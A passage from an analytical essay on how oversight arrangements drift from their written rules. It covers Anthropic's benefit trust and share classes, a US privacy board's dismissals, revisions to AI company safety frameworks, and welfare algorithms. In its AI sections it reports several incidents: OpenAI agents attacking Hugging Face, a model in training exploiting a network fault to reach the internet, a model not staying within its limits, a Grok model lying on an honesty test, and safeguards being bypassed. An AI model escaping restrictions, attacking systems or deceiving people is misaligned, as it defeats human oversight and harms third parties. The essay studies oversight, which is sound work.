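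The trust has also had empty seats. By early 2025, two of its five founding trustees had left and had not been replaced. Anthropic later announced that the law professor Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined and that two more founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, had finished their terms. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect one another, so Anthropic's managers can't simply leave seats empty, as the director of the benefits office could. But studies of foundation-owned companies suggest that they do best when the foundation's directors identify strongly with their role as owners. According to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, trustees with such short terms are unlikely to do so.

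Few people have a reason to make the trustees do their job. Morley and colleagues, who advised the company, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that Anthropic and sufficiently large groups of long-standing stockholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms. According to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, stockholders might well sue trustees who damaged the business but would be unlikely to sue trustees who permitted something unsafe and profitable.

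A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also overrule the trustees. Morley and colleagues call this a "failsafe" and explain that the required supermajority grows over time because the company expected to need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful.

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticised Anthropic for not publishing the voting thresholds. A few large investors might have held enough shares to reach them, and the threat of a vote could restrain the trustees even if no vote took place. A commenter replied that "powerless" was a great exaggeration, since an American president isn't powerless just because Congress can override a veto. The comparison is reasonable, but a president's remaining power depends on how easily opponents can reach two thirds, and outsiders didn't know the equivalent number for the trust.

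### Whether guardians are the hazard

Critics such as AI Lab Watch worry that the trust will do too little. Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard Law School, accept that risk but argue that self-appointed guardians of a company's mission may also do too much. Because such guardians don't answer to investors or lose money when they make a mistake, Fried and Reiter think they can harm both the company and its mission.

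The main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". The two sides settled their disputes privately for about 20 years. In July 2021 the independent directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli manufacturer's licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their Unilever investments, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. The directors had wanted to stop sales in Israel and the territories Israel controls, but in 2022 Unilever overrode them and gave the manufacturer everything it needed to continue those sales permanently.

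Fried and Reiter consider OpenAI in 2023 a second example of this. The board nearly wiped out the investors, and several safety-minded researchers eventually left to found competing companies. OpenAI may well have become less safe as a result. Fried and Reiter think the 2025 restructuring did little to reduce the danger, because the foundation still controls the company and investors can't remove the foundation's directors. They prefer Anthropic's design, which has what they call a "kill switch": a supermajority of stockholders can end the trust and remove the directors it chose. Fried and Reiter expect this to deter the trustees from acting as the guardians at the other two companies did.

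The argument rests on very few cases. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have had guardians with power over investors, and they count two as failures. The Ben & Jerry's arrangement lasted two decades before it failed, and nobody can know how safe OpenAI would have been if its board had never acted. Fried and Reiter also give much weight to investors' losses, which someone who fears a catastrophe might accept in exchange for a board that can say no.

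Still, their account and the *Harvard Law Review* chapter both describe a board that had the legal right to dismiss Altman but couldn't make the decision last. They disagree about the remedy. The chapter argues for reducing the influence of people who profit from the company, while Fried and Reiter want investors to be able to remove bad guardians. A removal power that deters reckless trustees will probably also deter good ones from a costly decision, since trustees can't be sure in advance how investors will judge it. Much therefore depends on who has the removal power and how hard it is to use.

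### Who can overrule the trust now that Anthropic is public

Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company now has five classes of stock. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the single Class T share, held by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors.

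| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, with 49.9% of the total on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |

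Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. While all seven remain, four of them can therefore control most stockholder decisions, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Before the offering, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power.

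Fried and Reiter wrote before these share classes were public, and the investors they had in mind may no longer hold the kill switch. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If the founders' votes count in a decision on the trust's future, everyone else has 49.9% of the vote, which is too little for even a simple majority.

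This may protect the trustees from investors who object to an expensive safety decision. But the seven founders include Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. On thezvi's reading, the managers the trust oversees are among the people who can overrule it. They would still need the employees' support, which the events at OpenAI suggest a popular chief executive might easily get.

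The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Each holds about 241 to 245 million Class A shares, counting certain stock options, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. A critic could call them the ultimate superstakeholders. The founders' case, as stated in the filing, is that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

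Google and Amazon each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic, but their Class N shares don't let them vote on most matters. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and it needs revenue to pay for them. A trust-appointed board that wanted to stop selling a model for six months would have to consider these bills even if no supplier threatened it.

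Because the trust chooses most of Anthropic's board, stock exchange rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from some normal requirements, such as having an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its current members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

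Strictly speaking, none of this is drift, because Anthropic announced the new classes in a public filing and the trust has kept its power to elect a majority. To judge whether that power is real, outsiders would need to see a case in which the trust's directors opposed the founders on something important. No such case is publicly known, which could mean that the directors and founders have agreed so far or that the directors gave way.

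### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

Public oversight bodies can lose their members too. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a small federal agency that reviews whether American counterterrorism programmes respect privacy and civil liberties. Congress created it in 2004 on the 9/11 Commission's recommendation and made it an independent agency in 2007. The president nominates its five members, and the Senate confirms them for six-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. The board can examine classified records but can't order an agency to stop anything.

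The board's reports have still mattered. In January 2014 a majority of the board concluded that the NSA's phone records programme had no adequate legal basis, and Congress ended the bulk collection the next year. In 2023 a majority recommended that the FBI get a court's approval before searching Section 702 data for information about Americans. The European Commission also cited the board as a safeguard when it approved transfers of Europeans' personal data to American companies that year.

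In January 2025 the Trump administration asked the board's three Democratic members to resign, and dismissed them when they refused. One seat was already vacant, so only one Republican member remained and the board lost its three-member quorum, although Congress had not changed the statute.

Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The statute doesn't say when a president may remove a member, so the government argued that he may do so at will. The members answered that Congress had deliberately made the board independent in 2007, when it also dropped wording under which members served at the president's pleasure. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton, who had restricted the phone records programme in 2009, ruled for the members. He reasoned that if the president could dismiss members at will, the board would depend on the authority it was supposed to oversee. In July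 a federal appeals court suspended his ruling while it considered the government's appeal, so the two members stayed out of office.

The Supreme Court had already taken a similar approach in May 2025, when it let the president keep members of the National Labor Relations Board and the Merit Systems Protection Board out of their posts while their lawsuits continued. Both agencies' statutes allow removal only on specific grounds, such as neglect of duty. The Court reasoned that both agencies probably exercise considerable executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president. In December 2025 it heard a case about Rebecca Slaughter, a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission. The commission's statute also limits the grounds for removal. The privacy board's members have a weaker case than Slaughter in that their statute doesn't mention removal, but a stronger one in that the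 board mostly investigates and advises, while the commission enforces the law against companies.

The president's side has a serious argument. Voters elect him to run the executive branch, and they can't remove a commissioner who does her job badly. Fried and Reiter's objection to guardians who answer to no one also applies to public officials. But the argument is weaker when applied to a board that has no power to run anything and exists to tell Congress and the public what the executive is doing.

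The dismissals happened within days, so they don't fit the pattern of a slowly widening gap. They were a breach if they were unlawful. If the president had the power to make them, the case for drift depends on what happens to the empty seats. Only Congress may abolish the board, but without a quorum the board can't do most of the work the statute assigns to it. This can happen without dismissals. The board also lacked a quorum from early 2017 until October 2018, as members left and the president and the Senate were slow to replace them. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the board's members can't elect their own successors, who are nominated by the president whose agencies they review.

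## Company safety frameworks: what was rewritten and what was followed

An AI company writes its own safety framework, so it can escape a requirement by rewriting it, without having to empty an oversight board. This makes drift harder to find in these frameworks than in surveillance or war powers. We have to track how the wording of each promise changes from version to version, and check separately whether the company did what each version required while it was in force.

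### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's central promise, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic can't keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

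When Anthropic replaced this version in October 2024, it kept the promise and listed four ways it had fallen short of the old text. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had also changed some test tasks without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and not designed the tests in one area to show the safety margin the policy required. In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded partly by changing the text. For example, it extended the interval between tests to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed work.

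Anthropic reported the shortfalls itself, the delay was only three days, and a six-month interval may produce better tests. But the remedy was much larger than the shortfall, since it doubled the time a model could go without a full round of testing. In this respect, Anthropic looks a little like the imaginary company that edits its framework every month to match what its staff already do.

Anthropic dropped the pause pledge from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Since then, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In version 3.4 (July 2026), Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies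 would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Some commitments to delay remain. They apply to "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
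| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
| Several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from the other two and is probably the closest to the present state of the industry. In April 2026 Anthropic added a statement that it remains free to pause in other circumstances. It already had that freedom, so the statement created no new duty.

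Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the early warning was narrow. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that the 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Anthropic added the broader exception in October 2024.

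Karnofsky also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that Anthropic employees had explicitly said more than a dozen times that the company was bound to pause, and had invited the commenter to hold it to that. If that is true, employees promised more in conversation than the company had in writing.

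Karnofsky's stronger argument is about honesty in testing. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". When a finding of danger could set the company back by months, the people who interpret the tests have a reason to find the model harmless. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic gave in to this pressure. But a company may well report a danger more candidly if doing so doesn't force it to stop.

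The timing fits his account, but it could also suggest that the company abandoned strict rules just as they were about to matter. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. However, crossing this threshold would have required a written case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model, and the company published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

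Under the policy, Anthropic's board approves changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the rewrite was an open revision rather than drift. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi disliked losing the commitments but thought it better to drop them officially than to break them silently later. That seems right, although the people who had relied on the pledge still lost it.

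### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has changed more often than the pause pledge, and in smaller steps. The table lists the main changes.

| Version | What counts as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: AI can fully automate entry-level research, or it can dramatically accelerate progress |
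| February 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | The doubling must be in the progress of AI capabilities overall, not in researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | A constant or slowing rate of progress doesn't count, even if it would be far slower without AI |

The April wording may set a higher bar than it appears to. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so the scale would have to grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a single year. Researchers who became twice as productive would probably achieve less than that, because computing power would still limit them.

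The July version also counts the threshold as crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic called the April change a clarification. It said it made the July change because the threshold should capture the start of dramatic *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors, and this had proved hard to define. Each explanation is reasonable, but both changes ruled out a reading under which the company would have crossed the threshold sooner.

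The wording may soon matter because METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled is close to the threshold. However, the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities and uses a different baseline. Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold. If it has, it must get an outside review of any risk report with significant redactions, and the commitments to delay could apply.

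### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI added its own exception for competition to its framework. The first version (OpenAI, 2023) limited the development and release of models according to their level of risk, and Williams and colleagues found nothing in it about rivals' models. The second version, in April 2025, allowed OpenAI to "adjust accordingly" if another developer released a model with high or critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would do so only if the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would disclose any adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's.

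In February 2025, Google DeepMind added a line to its framework saying that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The first version, from 2024, had no such condition, and the line was removed seven months after it was added. The company kept a narrower provision that lets it relax security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security.

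Meta's framework included a comparison with other models from the start. Under its February 2025 definition, a model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model could already help someone cause the same catastrophe, Meta's model would not be unique. Meta's promise to stop development at this threshold is one of the firmest in any framework, but it might never apply if Meta stays slightly behind its rivals.

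Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen companies with published frameworks consider risk relative to their competitors. The argument for doing so is that a determined attacker will use whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so strict safeguards on the others may not stop him.

The argument works less well for harms that depend on how many people use a model. Suppose two companies each receive 100 dangerous requests from people who won't try the other company's model if refused. The first company's safeguards stop 99 and the second's stop 90, so 11 requests succeed. If the first company lowers its safeguards until they stop 91, it still stops more than its rival, but 19 requests now succeed.

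The company also has to judge its rival's safeguards from the outside, and rivals keep some of them secret. Williams and colleagues note that companies struggle to assess even their own models. If each company underestimates its rivals' safeguards and relaxes its own a little, standards could fall across the industry without anyone deciding to lower them. Each framework permits this, so it would not be drift.

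### Changes that are hard to see

Outsiders can only object to a revision if they notice it. According to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, the April 2025 framework also dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. OpenAI didn't include this in its list of changes. The company was entitled to make the change and published the new text, so it wasn't drift, but readers had to compare the two documents to find it. Anthropic now promises to record differences between versions in a changelog, which will help readers find such changes if it is complete.

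Companies have also begun writing separate documents for regulators. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher, who writes about work by the Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety promises, considers it much thinner than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. OpenAI has a similar document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

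If Gallagher is right about the two documents, California can enforce the vaguer one, while the detailed promises stay voluntary. In that case, Anthropic could drop its pause pledge without having to justify the change to the state, although it did publish its reasons. A company has good reason to keep its legal duties separate from its more ambitious plans, because it would probably publish fewer of those plans if each one carried a possible fine.

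### Alleged breaches and the companies' replies

The clearest alleged breach involves xAI. In August 2025 the company published a framework saying it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. About a week later, by Gallagher's account, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding agents do.

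If the limit covered all models, this was a breach, and it came too soon after publication to be drift. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. The company may have made the model more honest to comply, in which case the limit worked as intended. But a score so close to the limit is weak evidence that the model's true rate of lying is below it. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that lied exactly half the time would score 49% or lower about a quarter of the time by chance.

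Google's disputes have mostly been about when it should publish a report. In March 2025 it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users and published the model card, a report on testing, about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that the card would come with general availability. A similar dispute followed in February 2026 when Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after "a material increase in performance", and the updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

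A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model, which is plausible but unproven. The rise in the score seems enough to trigger the promise whichever model Deep Think used. The further tests may have satisfied the promise, but Google hadn't published them.

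In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" in cybersecurity. A sentence in its safety framework appeared to require safeguards for such models against misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims the developers didn't intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its own report that its measures might not appear to meet this standard. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability.

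Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was clear. The operator interpreted a rule in a way that spared it some work, as the NSA did with "archived data", but here outsiders could read the rule and object within days. Those outsiders had nobody to appeal to before the release.

When a company follows its safety framework, outsiders may be unable to confirm it. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a way around the model's safeguards in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute couldn't verify the final version. OpenAI's framework requires it to minimise the risk sufficiently before release, but OpenAI itself decides what is sufficient.

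### Safeguards that companies applied as written

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is good evidence that a framework can change what a company does. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required it to make the case that a model was far enough from the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards, which are meant to prevent model theft and stop people from using a model to make biological and similar weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need these safeguards, but it applied them because it couldn't yet make that case, even though no incident had forced it to.

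Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security part of the same standard. The old text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, while the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was many users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. This may be correct, but the company relaxed a requirement just before having to meet it, which makes the Opus 4 case less impressive.

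Anthropic has also met some of the softer goals that replaced its old commitments. One was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, so the result is weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

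OpenAI's handling of its model Astra is the most important recent case. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said Astra might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, at which its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards even during development. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, and extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools.

On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the first at this level. The version OpenAI then released to the public refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. In November the company offered a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI did roughly what its framework required, at a real cost, though caution partly coincided with its commercial interest because it hopes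 to sell this restricted access more widely.

### Whether frameworks or incidents caused the pauses of 2026

Astra's rating came less than a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it can't be credited to the framework alone. The table lists the main restraints of that period, with the written rules and incidents that might explain them.

| Restraint | Did the company's framework call for it? | What had just happened |
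|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some work on Astra, August | Yes, if Astra was at the Critical level | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run, August | Partly | The attack and the first signs of Astra's abilities |
| OpenAI stops training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, September | Not clearly | An agent got around network restrictions |
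| OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Unclear | The model did badly in internal tests |
| Anthropic delays training its next model, November | No | No incident, according to Anthropic |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the August training pause to both the attack and the evidence about Astra. The framework probably explains why OpenAI treated Astra differently from its other models. OpenAI also stopped many research tasks that could run code or reach the internet, which the attack better explains because OpenAI stopped them before it had assessed Astra. It restarted the largest run on 28 August.

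On 20 September, a model in training exploited a fault in the system that translates internet addresses and gained limited access to the internet. In response, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved it after internal tests in which it didn't reliably stay within the limits it had been given. Safety frameworks are meant to catch problems this way. But the decision became public eight days after the September incident, and OpenAI might have taken the same test result less seriously in June. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a new process in which staff must provide stronger evidence of a model's alignment throughout training. The company expects this to slow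 its releases.

Incidents also led OpenAI to write stricter rules. Since August, if its monitoring system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The company said this was not solely a response to the Hugging Face incident, because its models were reaching thresholds it had mostly drafted in 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. No finished version appears to be public yet.

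Companies have sometimes delayed or withheld models without an incident prompting them or a rule requiring it. In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from the general public because of its skill at cyberattacks, although the Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. On 30 November it announced that it would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and might wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work.

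Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on the next one. Dario Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he rejects a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

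Anthropic paused nine months after dropping its pledge to pause. This counts against the view that a company will slow down only if its rules force it to. But the company was under outside pressure. More than 100 people had protested outside its offices on the day its shares began trading, and several prominent safety researchers had left in the preceding months. Its share price rose about 7% after the announcement, so investors evidently didn't expect the six-week pause to cost much. Under the old pledge, outsiders could have argued about when Anthropic had to stop and what it had to do before starting again, but now the company decides both.

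These cases suggest that frameworks mostly affect how a company releases a model, and that incidents have more effect on whether it stops work. When a model reached or approached a threshold and nothing had gone wrong, as with Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the company added safeguards and released it. OpenAI stopped work on a large scale only after its agents had escaped. Anthropic's November delay doesn't fit this pattern, and there are too few cases to be confident in it.

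### The "moving goalposts" charge

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, made the broadest criticism of the rewrites. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and reviewers wrote that this "moving goalpost" had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

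The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers assessed evidence only up to 3 June, before any of the pauses described above. Their finding about the pledges doesn't depend much on their opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new texts, but the grades depend more on judgment. Anthropic's overall grade was the same as in the previous edition, although the company had dropped its pledge in between.

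The companies' best defence for rewriting their rules is that they wrote the first versions before anyone knew how to measure the risks. For example, Anthropic's 2023 policy required a sixfold margin between the models it tested and the dangerous level, but the company later found that nobody could estimate such a margin reliably. It also concluded that an early threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own would have triggered strict safeguards too soon. A company that kept such rules for the sake of consistency would spend effort on the wrong things.

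But this defence doesn't cover the pause pledge. Better measurement would, if anything, make such a pledge easier to apply. Anthropic dropped the pledge mainly because competitors might not stop, which was as foreseeable in 2023 as in 2026. Two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power wouldn't tolerate the cost.

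If the companies were only learning, we might also expect them to tighten their rules about as often as they loosened them. Anthropic did tighten some rules. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers, and in July it promised to disclose every redaction in the reports' public versions. It also commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed its procedures. These changes make the company explain more of what it does, but the changes to the pause pledge, the research threshold and ASL-3 security made the policy less likely to force it to stop or delay.

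Timing can help show whether a company revised its framework because it had learned something or because the old rules were inconvenient. A revision is more convincing if the company publishes it before knowing whether its next model would pass under the old text. Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 security eight days before it released the first model that had to meet the standard, when it must have known how well its security was working. OpenAI is now rewriting its framework after Astra reached the highest threshold, so it will choose the new rules with a good idea of which of its models they would restrict.

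## How often drift occurs: the measured evidence

Most of the cases so far came to light because something went wrong. Two airliners crashed, a court learned that it had received false reports, and a company's agents broke into another company's systems. These cases show that practice can depart from the written text, but not how often. Finding that out would also require looking at ordinary arrangements that nobody has had a reason to investigate.

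Suppose a researcher measures how often benefits offices drift by picking 100 at random from those that require clerks to check every flag. She plants 50 wrong flags in each office's queue in the first year and again in the third. If the clerks in one office catch 45 the first time and only 20 the second, practice there has probably drifted. If they catch 20 both times, the problem is more likely under-implementation. If the director issued a new written rule between the two tests telling clerks to check only half the flags, we'd expect this open revision to reduce the number caught from 45 to about 22.

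A good test therefore needs a text that stays the same, or at least a record of how it changed. It also has to measure practice the same way on two or more dates, using cases that weren't picked for having failed. No published study of AI oversight seems to meet all of these conditions, but several meet some.

### Six American welfare algorithms

The most direct attempt to measure change over time is *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, a preprint by Dedyaev (2026), a researcher at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow. He followed six systems run by American states and counties from their launch to one or two later dates to see whether they moved from supporting people to controlling them. His main indicator is who bears the loss when the software is wrong. If it wrongly flags a woman for fraud and the agency stops her payments, she bears the loss, but if it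 wrongly predicts that she needs help, the state pays for help she didn't need.

Dedyaev coded each system on six features:

- whether its actual function matched its stated purpose
- how well appeals worked
- how closely the law tied people's entitlements to the system
- where in the process a person exercised judgement
- which results the agency advertised
- who bore the cost of false positives

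With 14 points in time, this gave 84 codes, which he based on 52 documents. He expected to find a ratchet. Ordinary politics would push systems towards control, because an agency can count the money it saves within a budget year but can't easily count the crises it prevents. Moving systems back would take a court, a legislature or a scandal.

The table gives his findings, with the closest category under the stricter definition of drift.

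| System | What Dedyaev found | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, unemployment fraud (MiDAS) | Accusations became automatic and appeals practically inaccessible | Possibly drift, in the appeals |
| New York, unemployment fraud | An emergency tool became permanent and appeals got worse | Possibly drift, in the appeals |
| Illinois, Medicaid health plans | The law tied patients more closely to the plan an algorithm chose | Open revision |
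| Allegheny County, child welfare | Almost no movement in nine years | No drift |
| Los Angeles County, homelessness prevention | No movement towards control in four years | No drift |
| Washington State, young people leaving foster care | The legislature twice strengthened support | Open revision |

Michigan's system, MiDAS, is the most serious case. From 2013 it could label people who received unemployment benefits as fraudsters without human involvement, and demand repayment plus a large penalty. It falsely accused about 40,000 people. A lawsuit led to a settlement in 2017, and the legislature amended the law that year. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court recognised that victims could claim damages, and in 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement, which would be about $500 each if shared equally among those falsely accused.

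Dedyaev writes that a single decision started the automatic accusations, but that stopping them took nine years. He also dates the accusations to 2013–2015, so the nine years seem to describe how long victims waited for the ruling on damages. His broader point still holds in a weaker form, because the state could start the system much faster than anyone could repair the harm.

New York State's labour department introduced its fraud detection in 2020, during the pandemic, and then made it part of normal operations. The department claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion in fraud, but when the state comptroller's auditors asked for evidence, it couldn't document the figure and refused to hand over the data they needed to check it. The true figure might still be large. The auditors had no power to compel an answer, and a bill on the subject passed the Assembly but never got a vote in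 the Senate.

Appeals in New York also became harder to win. Dedyaev reports that the appeal board came to presume claimants guilty, that officials found fraud without having to prove intent, and that claimants struggled to reach a member of staff. This is probably the closest his study comes to drift in the strict sense, because people kept their right of appeal while it became less and less effective. However, he measured how well appeals worked, not how far they departed from the law. If the law never required proof of intent, officials who found fraud without it were following the law.

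### The systems that did not move towards control

The ratchet did not take hold in half of Dedyaev's cases. Los Angeles County uses its software to find people who may be about to lose their homes, so that staff can offer help. There was political pressure, since California's state auditor had found that the state spent $24 billion on homelessness between 2018 and 2023 while the number of homeless people kept rising. But the software cannot punish anyone. Staff make the decisions, nobody's legal entitlements depend on the output, and outside researchers evaluate the programme. Dedyaev treats some of his codes here as provisional because a key experiment is still unpublished.

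Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a tool to help screen child welfare reports since 2016. The tool has faced two rounds of commissioned evaluation, an academic audit, a national press investigation and federal scrutiny over civil rights. Dedyaev writes that none of this changed a single feature. Published figures show how often staff override the tool, so he could check that their judgement had some effect. But families still had no way to appeal, so stability also preserved the faults. He also says the county later began to advertise more supportive results, which is hard to reconcile with "not a single feature" and would be a small move against the ratchet.

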